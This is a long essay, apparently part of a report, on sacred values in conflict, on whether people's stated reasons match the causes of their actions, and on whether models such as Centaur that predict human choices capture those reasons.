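The order of the steps is uncertain for the same reason. Most of the studies measured everything at once, and a person who has already decided to fight may come to trust his comrades because he has to. Two experiments give better evidence about causes. In one, Spaniards read an invented report that most of their compatriots considered Spain spiritually strong, or one that most considered it weak. In the other, participants read either a report that most Spaniards had confidence in the country or an unrelated one about electric cars. The reports of strength and confidence both raised stated willingness to sacrifice for Spain, but accounted for only about 5% and 2% of the variation in it.

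The studies support a limited answer to Milley. People's answers about their values and their group are related to the sacrifices they say they would make, and on the front line those answers were a better guide than their estimates of physical strength. The researchers did not use the answers to forecast a battle, so the studies do not show whether they could have predicted the fall of Kabul or the defence of Kyiv. The researchers also obtained every measurement by asking people questions, with tablets recording the fighters' answers, so the research does not show that anyone could measure resolve from troop movements or heart rates.

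### Offers that backfire

Observers can also be wrong about whether a committed person's resistance will rise or fall. Someone who sees a peace deal as a bargain will expect a better offer to meet less resistance. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this expectation in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. About half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

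All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but some opposed it absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% thought the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. More than 80% of the refugees held a similar view about their right to return to their former homes, and 54% of the students held it about both that right and Jerusalem. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists, for whom the issue is a sacred value.

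The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three hypothetical deals. In one of the settler experiments, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The students' basic deal was to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years, and the third instead added a formal Israeli declaration giving up what Israel regarded as its sacred right to the West Bank.

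Participants who opposed compromise but did not treat the issue as sacred responded to the money as a bargainer would expect. They were less angry about the improved deal and less supportive of violence against it. The absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they look for a difference only in the predicted direction, but the main differences among students and settlers would remain significant under stricter two-tailed tests.

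Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of their level under the basic deal. Among absolutist refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater hope of peace probably does not explain the effect.

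A forecaster who looked only at averages could miss opposing reactions to an offer. If half of a population becomes more willing to accept it and the other half becomes less willing by the same amount, the average does not change, and the offer appears to have had no effect.

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the money caused the extra anger. It is less certain that only some people reacted this way because the issue was sacred to them, since experimenters cannot assign sacred values at random. The absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as how far they trusted whoever was paying. An offer of money also implies that a homeland has a price, and a man who would quietly accept compensation might still be furious at that suggestion. His anger would make sense, and an observer who understood it could have predicted the backfire.

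Brain scans provide some indirect support for the idea that people do not weigh sacred values like other goods. Gómez and colleagues summarise scans of Moroccan immigrants in Spain who supported armed jihad, and of supporters of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. When these people considered their sacred values, their brains were less active in areas that neuroscientists associate with deliberation and weighing gains and losses. Those areas also do other things, so the scans cannot establish how anyone was reasoning.

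Later studies found the backfire effect elsewhere. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, embedded experiments in a survey of 1,997 Iranians. A fairly small minority treated nuclear energy as a sacred value, and both economic rewards and penalties made them angrier and more opposed to a deal. The issue had become sacred only recently, which suggests that a value can have this effect without centuries of tradition behind it. An earlier and much smaller study had a similar result. According to Begley, in *when nukes become sacred*, young Iranians who held the programme sacred expected less public support for a deal if the European Union added $40 billion to it.

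The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran as reporting that material offers can backfire among Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Atran, Jeremy Ginges and Douglas Medin worked on both the Israeli-Palestinian and the Iranian experiments, so the results are not independent. The participants were also reacting to hypothetical deals, and people might be more or less flexible if a government offered a real treaty and real money.

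### Misreading other people's motives

The bargainer's mistake comes from assuming that people pursue their own interests by weighing what they stand to gain and lose, an assumption that may also be built into language models. Ginges and Atran argue that it cannot account for political violence and self-sacrifice, because some people act on principle even when doing so conflicts with their prospects. In the settler experiments, the assumption correctly predicted the direction of the response for the 54% who were not absolutists, but it predicted the wrong direction for the rest.

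Observers can also misjudge what motivates committed people. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges describe five studies of American Democrats and Republicans, Israelis and Palestinians, with nearly 3,000 participants in total. People thought their own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and their rivals by hate. Young's explanation, as reported by her university, Boston College, is that we see our own people caring for one another every day but see our rivals mainly in conflict. On this account, a Palestinian who meets settlers only at checkpoints and in confrontations has little chance to see what they love.

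Each side may still be wrong about itself, since people may flatter their own group and are not always reliable about their own motives. The asymmetry shows that the two accounts conflict, but it would take further evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

Offering absolutists money made them less willing to compromise, but Waytz and colleagues also found that paying observers to judge accurately corrected their error. This suggests that the error came from a lack of effort or attention as much as a lack of ability, and that people can describe a rival's motives more fairly when they have a reason to try.

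### When outsiders do better

Outsiders sometimes recognise commitment from a great distance. Gómez and Atran asked Spaniards to rate ISIS, Spain and the United States with the same slider that the fighters in Iraq used. The Spaniards judged ISIS physically weaker than either country but spiritually stronger. The fighters, who had faced ISIS in battle, also rated it physically weaker than the United States but spiritually stronger. In another of the studies, Spaniards thought that ISIS members would consider themselves stronger in spirit than in body, which is close to what captured ISIS fighters had told the researchers. The Spaniards did not need to share ISIS's values to see that conviction was its main strength. But they had probably learned this from news of attacks, and their agreement with the fighters doesn't show that they could predict what ISIS would do.

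An outsider may predict people better than they predict themselves. A woman who announces in January that she will run every morning may be sincere, but she is judging by how determined she feels now. Her sister, who remembers the last three Januaries, may be right to doubt her. Similarly, the hostel clerk who cannot see why Ana's vow should matter more than her bad knee may have met hundreds of pilgrims with knees like hers. If most of them swore that they would walk to the shrine and took the bus within a week, he has good reason to think that she will too.

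His forecast is most reliable if Ana resembles the pilgrims he remembers. If many of them had told friends they would finish but had promised nothing to God, his record of them could mislead him about her. He could ask her about the vow, but he probably shouldn't test it by offering to pay for her taxi home.

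## Whether the reasons people report are the reasons they act on

If the hostel clerk asks Ana why she is still walking, she will tell him about her promise. She could be honest and still be wrong, because even though she made the promise, she may keep walking to get a month away from her job.

### Davidson's problem

The American philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of action on this difficulty in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Some thought that a reason explains an action by showing what kind of action it is. For example, once we learn that a driver is about to turn, we see that his raised arm is a signal.

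Davidson agreed that reasons do this. On his account, someone who acts for a reason favours actions of some kind, whether from desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that his action is of that kind. He called this combination of attitude and belief the primary reason. Ana's primary reason might be her conviction that people must keep their vows and her belief that walking to the shrine will keep hers.

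Davidson argues that the reason someone acts on must also be a cause of the action. A driver may know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and raise his arm at the right moment, but only to wave to a friend. He has a reason to signal, but that isn't why he raises his arm. An account that mentions only how well a reason fits an action therefore leaves out what we mean by "because". Causation would supply the missing part, and Davidson could find nothing else that did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes the centre of his case as the claim that we have many reasons for acting as we did, and only causation can pick out the one we acted on. His argument therefore depends on there being no other way to pick out that reason.

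Critics objected that causes require laws, and that nobody can state a law about what people with a given motive will do. Davidson replied that nobody can say which blows will break which windows either, yet someone who sees a rock go through a window knows what broke it. Some law must cover the event, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that isn't stated in terms of windows or vows. If he is right, Ana's friend could know why Ana set out this morning without being able to predict whether she will tomorrow.

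Another objection was that we know our own reasons without gathering evidence, which is not how we usually learn about causes. Davidson accepted that we seldom need evidence, but he denied that we are always right. He imagined a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The man may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. Davidson thought such mistakes especially likely when one motive pleases us and the other does not. Ana, for example, would presumably prefer her motive to be keeping a vow rather than avoiding her office.

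### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later recognised that causation is not enough. He described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber realises that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally or for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The obvious repair is to require that the reason cause the action in the right way, but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

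The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already offered a different account in her book *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the person's reason, applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully say that she didn't know she was doing it. When it does apply, she knows what she is doing without observing herself. Ana knows she is heading for the shrine without having to work it out from her boots and her route, as the clerk does.

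Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Anscombe called a person's knowledge of her own intentional action "practical knowledge". It is more like the shopper's list, because the action is supposed to match it.

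Davidson's counterexample to Anscombe is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the last ones will be legible. If they are, he is making ten legible copies intentionally, though he doesn't know it. Anscombe's defenders can answer that he knows what he is doing under some other description, such as pressing hard to make copies.

Her account has more trouble with Ana's two motives. Ana may know without observation that she is walking to the shrine, but not know whether she is doing it for the vow or the holiday. One answer is to look at how she organises the walk. If a farmer gave her a lift for two kilometres while she was too tired to object, she might go back and walk them to keep her vow, but she would not do so for a holiday. Davidson could reply that she goes back because the vow motivates her, which is the causal claim again.

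### People who explain what did not happen

If a reported reason is a claim about a cause, psychologists can check it by controlling the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments that did this and reached a pessimistic conclusion about such reports. In one, volunteers who had received painful electric shocks agreed to take a second series. Some heard that the research was important, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker justification learned faster and reacted less to the shocks, as measured by skin conductance. The usual explanation is that they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain than the first group.

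In another experiment, people with a phobia of snakes listened to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before an electric shock but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were only noise. When asked, the people who had believed the sounds were their heartbeat did not say they were any less afraid.

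In most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson collected, the treatment changed what people did without significantly changing what they said about their feelings or motives. Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers how closely what people said correlated with what they did. Only three researchers still had the data and could supply the correlation, which was close to zero in each case.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain their behaviour by consulting a theory about what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking inward. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this view, a pilgrim who says that faith kept her going would be drawing on a common belief about what motivates pilgrims.

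Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The experiments also concern influences that the researchers had disguised, so it is hardly surprising that people failed to mention them. The findings may therefore not apply to Ana's vow, which nobody hid from her.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of women's faces, and six times the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those occasions, the experimenter had secretly used a card trick to swap in the face they had rejected. Participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even after the experiment,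 70% remained undetected, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Many participants justified the choice they had not made, which psychologists call confabulation. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others mentioned features that this face lacked, so they may still have remembered something of their original preference. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of the explanations for real and swapped choices found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were. Someone reading only the transcripts would therefore have had little basis for telling the true reasons from the invented ones.

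Preferring one stranger's face to another is very different from keeping a vow, and people may never have had a reason for the preference that they could put into words. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications in more serious matters, including moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

### Did they really not notice?

People might notice a swap but be too polite or puzzled to mention it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility again by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Each participant chose between pictures on a computer, and eight times the screen then showed the rejected picture for five seconds before the experimenter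 asked for an explanation.

With colour photographs, 41 participants mentioned 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, the participants picked out 84% of them, with less than one false alarm each on average. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues estimate that up to 33 of the 41 noticed some swaps without mentioning them. Nine of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

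The results were less clear for faces, which the original study had used. Another 23 participants mentioned 60% of the swaps, but afterwards they identified only 29% of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never reported, but pupils can respond to an unexpected picture without the person consciously noticing the change. Participants may also remember later which picture they preferred without having noticed the swap when it happened. The study is good evidence that earlier experiments exaggerated choice blindness, but weaker evidence that it never occurs.

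It does not make people's explanations more trustworthy, though. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. One was audibly surprised by the first two swaps but explained the supposed choice anyway. If these participants knew what they had chosen, they were not deceived about themselves, but they still gave a false account of why they chose it. Anyone who learns about people from their stated reasons, as a language model does, has to allow for speakers who are just going along with the question.

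### When stated reasons match choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how accurately people report their reasons when nobody is tricking them, which neither of those lines of research did. Participants made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the researchers varied these between choices. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

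The researchers then estimated how much each attribute had really mattered. In the standard model, a person multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds up the results:

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A huge home with a terrible kitchen scores 1 for size and 0 for kitchen, so it is worth 0.75 to her. A small home with a perfect kitchen scores 0.2 and 1, so it is worth 0.35, and she chooses the huge one. A computer can work backwards from all 100 of her choices, searching for the weights that fit them best. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. Only about 40% of these participants used the full calculation, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

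The weights people reported were close to the weights reflected in their choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. It fell only slightly when the researchers left out people who had an easier task because they had used a single attribute. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44, and the senior faculty among them 0.32.

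Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves as an onlooker would. They showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid to work out the weights. The observers' estimates reached correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants described their own choices more accurately than these well-informed observers did, perhaps by looking inward or perhaps by drawing on memories and opinions of themselves that the observers lacked. Participants were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

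These conditions favoured accurate and frank reports, because the attributes were laid out in a table, participants had instructions to pay attention to how they chose, and there is little shame in wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate, or less frank, when social biases influence a choice.

The method would also be hard to apply to Ana. It can estimate how much kitchen quality matters because kitchens vary from home to home. Ana's vow is the same every morning, so we can't tell from her thirty decisions to set out how much it influences them. And if the vow is a sacred value for her, she may not be weighing it against her knee at all.

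### "We've always done it this way"

Some people who take part in painful rituals give hardly any reason for doing so. The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas has lived among fire-walkers in Spain and Greece and recorded their heart rates. He also studies a Hindu festival in Mauritius where some celebrants drag chariots by hooks through their skin. In UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, he says he gets "all sorts of answers" when he asks people why they take part. The most common answer is that they don't know, and do it because they have always done it this way.

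That answer includes both an admission of ignorance and a "because", and the two may address different questions. A villager who is asked "Why do you do this?" may think the visitor wants to know why the village has such a custom, and he may have no idea. Xygalatas's own work suggests that painful rituals strengthen the bonds between people. In Mauritius, those who had performed the most intense rituals, and the families and friends who had watched them, gave more than twice as much to charity as those who had performed a milder one. A fire-walker who has never heard of this possible effect may still know his own motive.

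A villager who says "we've always done it" can be giving a complete reason for his own action. He values keeping up what his people do and believes that walking on embers is one of those things, so he has a primary reason in Davidson's sense. Anscombe also thought that a motive could be backward-looking, as revenge and gratitude are. Ana is grateful for her brother's recovery, and a villager's motive might likewise be what his grandparents did. Anscombe even allowed "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to her question "Why?", much as "none" is a proper answer to someone who asks how much money you have in your pocket.

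But the same words could come from a man who walks out of habit, or who enjoys it and finds that awkward to say to a professor. Xygalatas notes that people admit that rituals make them feel good, especially when they perform them together. A researcher could try to tell these motives apart by asking the man what he would do if a historian proved that a schoolteacher had invented the ceremony in 1950. If he would lose interest, its age matters to him. If he would still walk, the tradition may matter less to him than the company or the excitement. The motive probably differs from one walker to the next. A researcher who wrote down "no reason" for all of them would miss those who act out of loyalty to the custom, and one who wrote down "social bonding" would be treating the ritual's effect on the village as each man's reason for walking.

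### What survives when someone credits her faith

When Ana told her friend that she had promised and her brother was alive, she gave him evidence about what caused her to keep walking. She also committed herself to the view that a promise to God is worth a damaged knee, which gave him a right to hold her to it. If she took a taxi over the last hill, he could ask her about the promise, and it would be very odd for her to reply that she had been mistaken about the causes of her behaviour.

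The experiments mostly weaken the remark as evidence. They show that people can fluently give reasons that played no part in a decision, but Morris and colleagues show that people can also report their reasons accurately when the considerations were clearly in front of them. Ana's promise was in front of her every day, so her account deserves more weight than the clerk's guess, though it doesn't prove that the holiday played no part.

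Suppose she says instead that her faith kept her going. This is a stronger causal claim than "I promised", because it implies that she would have stopped without faith, and she has made the walk only once, so she has no walk without faith to compare it with. It is also what her priest and the other pilgrims would expect to hear, so by Nisbett and Wilson's account she might say it whether or not it was true. She can have a promise in mind as she walks, but faith in the practical sense is a disposition, and people are not always the best judges of their own dispositions. She may know that she was keeping a promise and only suppose that faith, rather than pride, enabled her to keep it.

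The sentence is much harder to overturn as a statement of what she stands by. She credits God, or her trust in him, with getting her to the shrine, and declares that she means to go on trusting him. No discovery about what moved her on the twentieth day would show that she doesn't mean it. Such a declaration can be sincere even when the history behind it is false. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier reports that people who received a choice they had not made sometimes shifted their preferences or political attitudes towards it. A voter who comes to believe in a policy he never ticked can't be relied on to report his past choice, but he may well vote for the policy next time.

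Ana could still be saying what her priest wants to hear, just as some of the participants gave reasons for choosing pictures they knew they had not chosen. Her friend would learn more from a diary entry she wrote on the tenth day, when her knee hurt and she didn't yet know she would finish.

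## Whether a model that predicts choices captures the reasons for them

Ana's friend has to decide how much to trust what she says about the walk. A system that only forecasts her behaviour doesn't face this problem, since it succeeds whenever she does what it predicted. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a system, Centaur, by training a language model on records of psychology experiments. Other researchers have disputed whether we can learn anything from its success about why people choose as they do.

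### How Centaur learned to predict choices

The records cover 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues transcribed the records by hand into ordinary language, so that each text contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did. In a gardening task, for instance, the participant reads how leafy and branchy a tree is, presses one key to plant it or another to reject it, then sees how many points the choice earned.

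To build Centaur, the researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. They left those numbers unchanged and trained only an added set, 0.15% as large. The training worked as it does for other language models, except that it corrected only the model's predictions of participants' responses, not its predictions of the rest of the text, so it rewarded Centaur only for matching what people did.

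To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants and scored its forecasts of these people's choices by average negative log-likelihood:

score = −(1/T) × Σ log p(the choice the person made)

Here T is the number of choices, and p is the probability the forecast gave to the option the person picked. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.1 scores 2.30. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The researchers compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models from psychology, each designed for a particular kind of task.

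| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments on which the researchers compared them. In the second test, Centaur had trained on a task about spaceships that search planets for treasure, and had to predict people's choices in the same task with magic carpets instead. The training data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and no logic problems.

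Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They say the next step is to translate the model into such a theory, implicitly conceding that it isn't one yet.

### Forecasting a choice and making one

Centaur forecasts a person's next choice using that person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) examined how it behaves when it has only its own earlier choices to use. They explain the difference with a program that repeats the last choice. For example, a person might be choosing between two slot machines when the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The person notices after a few losses and switches. The program forecasts nearly every choice correctly, because people mostly stay with the same machine, but it misses the switch. If the program plays the game itself, it may never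 switch.

A program like this would correctly predict Ana's choice on almost every morning of her pilgrimage, but not on the morning after a priest released her from her vow.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the slot-machine game, using a simulated learner as the benchmark. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did, but when each model played the game itself, Llama switched machines more like the learner did. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine long after it had stopped paying well. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model did, and it made many more errors than people do when it sorted the cards itself.

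Binz and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and had Centaur play three games by itself. In one, people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. Those with six are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points on average compared with 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues ran the same game and found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur's play the way it affects people's. Binz and colleagues measured total reward and estimated overall exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine as the game went on. A model could match people on the first two measures without adjusting to the number of choices left, and the game is designed to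 test that adjustment.

Namazova and colleagues also think the original comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used a single set of parameters for everyone.

### Do the forecasts follow the instructions?

A participant's reason for pressing a key depends on what the instructions say the key does. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore altered the instructions in the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened. Another kept only the sequence of keys the person had pressed. A third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

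Centaur's forecasts got worse in every version, so it uses the instructions. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions or with false ones. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Ding comparing this to a student who prepares so heavily for an exam that he learns tricks for guessing the answers.

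The order to answer "J" is the least convincing of these tests, because the rest of the text still showed a person pressing other keys, and anyone predicting her choices would sensibly conclude that she was ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions is not decisive either, because a reader could work out much of the gardening task from the trees and the points. The test that left only the sequence of keys is harder to explain away. That sequence contains no trees, points or goals, so Centaur must have relied on something that no participant would have given as her reason.

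### Behaviour without a theory of the mind

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. They say a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory would predict that people remember long lists of words better than short ones. They think Centaur could reproduce that pattern as easily as the real one, because it can probably model any data with enough statistical regularity.

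Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with similar overall statistics with only 35%. This shows that the trained model's predictions are specific to human behaviour. It doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, because they object to the training method. The same method could have produced a model of the artificial player just as readily, given records of its moves.

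Orr and colleagues also note that people did many of the original experiments with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received a written version never tested on people. According to Science (2025), critics complained that Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that behaved like a person under unusual instructions might offer no theoretical insight, because predicting behaviour does not explain it.

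Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a system can fit human choices about as well as Centaur without resembling a human mind. They used the spaceship task, in which a first choice usually leads to one planet but sometimes to another, and a second choice may then win treasure. They gave five general-purpose language models a file describing how the rewards worked, but did not train them on the experiments. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better).

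A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues undermines their own comparison of ordinary language models with Centaur. The file they used included the current round's reward information, which participants don't have when choosing. When the researchers removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that random guessing would get. They also acknowledge that they estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur.

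Their other argument is that Centaur works differently from people. Psychologists think people do the spaceship task by adjusting their expectations after each reward, planning with a mental map of which choice leads where, and holding a few items in a limited memory. Da Pelo and colleagues list four such features and find that Centaur has only one, the ability to keep earlier rounds available. Its weights don't change during a session, and nothing in its design explicitly calculates a plan. They accept that some of its behaviour looks like planning, but don't count planning among its features. A network might still compute something equivalent to a plan while producing its answer. To find out, researchers would have to examine its internal activity, which Binz and colleagues suggest doing.

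### Right choices, wrong sensitivities

Language models without Centaur's extra training tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts and simulations with a large collection of human decisions. The forecasts and simulations, from models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, were closer to expected value theory than people's actual choices were. This theory is the expected-utility rule with amounts of money in place of utilities, so it doesn't account for the caution that leads many people to take a sure payment over a gamble worth more on average.

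People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their actions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how we expect one another to behave more than how we actually behave. We should perhaps expect this of systems that learn from writing, since writers often explain an action by making it look sensible. A model that does the same could produce a good reason for Ana's walk and still predict poorly what she will do on a wet morning with a sore knee.

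These were leading models in 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that newer and larger models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but that advanced models often give the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. But the study tested the models' own decisions, and a model could choose like a person without predicting people's choices well.

Choosing like a person doesn't require weighing things like a person, either. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products, in a benchmark of about 140,000 questions. Their standard for human behaviour came from earlier consumer research and a recent economic theory. On this theory, a shopper values a jar of jam roughly as

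value = a × quality − b × price

and the setting changes the weights a and b. In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so quality counts for more and price for less. In a convenience store, jam is a staple, and price matters more. Someone who buys the expensive jar in the farm shop does so because the shop has changed what she pays attention to.

The models' choices fitted this theory. Every model chose the premium version more often when the question described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it described a routine replacement, and the average model did so more than twice as often. For the ten models where they could do so, the researchers then varied the prices and the quality in small steps to measure how strongly each influenced the choice. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the combinations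 of model and setting. About 25% would have fitted the theory if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random. Both changes went the wrong way in 12% of the combinations, and in the rest one was right and the other wrong.

All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality, and doubling the premium version's relative price made them about 15 percentage points less likely to choose it. They chose the better jam in the expected setting, but apparently not because the setting changed how they weighed price and quality. Sun and colleagues did not test new human participants, so part of the mismatch could come from a mistake in the theory about people.

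### Adding the person's own account

Centaur's only information about a participant is her responses in one session. A system might do better if it also had her account of herself. In 2024, Park and colleagues built artificial stand-ins for more than 1,000 people by giving a language model a transcript of an interview with each person. According to *The AI interviewer*, they reported that the stand-ins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, nearly as reliably as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Researchers now often call a stand-in for a particular person a digital twin.

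The comparison with people's own consistency matters because nobody answers a long questionnaire identically twice. If Ana repeated 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later, a twin that matched 75 of the originals would be nearly as consistent with them as Ana herself.

But an interview contains much besides reasons. It may reveal that Ana is 52, goes to Mass and lives near her brother, and those facts alone would help with many survey questions. To find out whether her reasons add anything, researchers would have to compare a twin given the whole interview with one given the interview minus every passage in which she explains herself. They would also have to test the twins on what she does. Her survey answers are self-descriptions too, so a twin that had learned her picture of herself could predict them well even if the picture were wrong.

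### The argument from prediction to reasons

The case for thinking that a successful predictor has captured people's reasons can be set out in four steps:

1. The system predicts people's choices accurately in many kinds of situation, including new ones.
2. It could not do this unless something in it corresponded to whatever produces those choices.
3. People's reasons are among the things that produce their choices.
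4. So something in the system corresponds to people's reasons.

Centaur partly satisfies the first premise, at least when it forecasts one choice at a time. The second premise is much weaker. The program that repeats the last choice is accurate for long stretches, yet nothing in it corresponds to noticing a loss. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) observes that one pattern of risky choices might come from dislike of risk, dislike of losses, a simple rule of thumb, or a combination of these. The second premise becomes more plausible as the situations become more varied, because a shortcut that works in one will often fail in another.

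Davidson would accept the third premise, since he thought the reasons we act on cause what we do. But Centaur's data are mostly about learning and decision-making, and in many of the tasks every participant is trying to earn points. The data therefore show much more about how people pursue a goal than about which goals they would suffer for, and a model that predicted them perfectly might contain nothing that corresponds to a vow.

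Even if the conclusion were true, nobody could find the reasons just by looking at the system's internal numbers. Someone would have to ask the system to put them into words, and Wang thinks researchers are then likely to give it too much credit. He distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires good evidence connecting the account to whatever produced the decision. A system that correctly forecasts Ana's next stage and then writes a moving paragraph about her promise has done the first two. It might have written the same paragraph about any pilgrim, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made.

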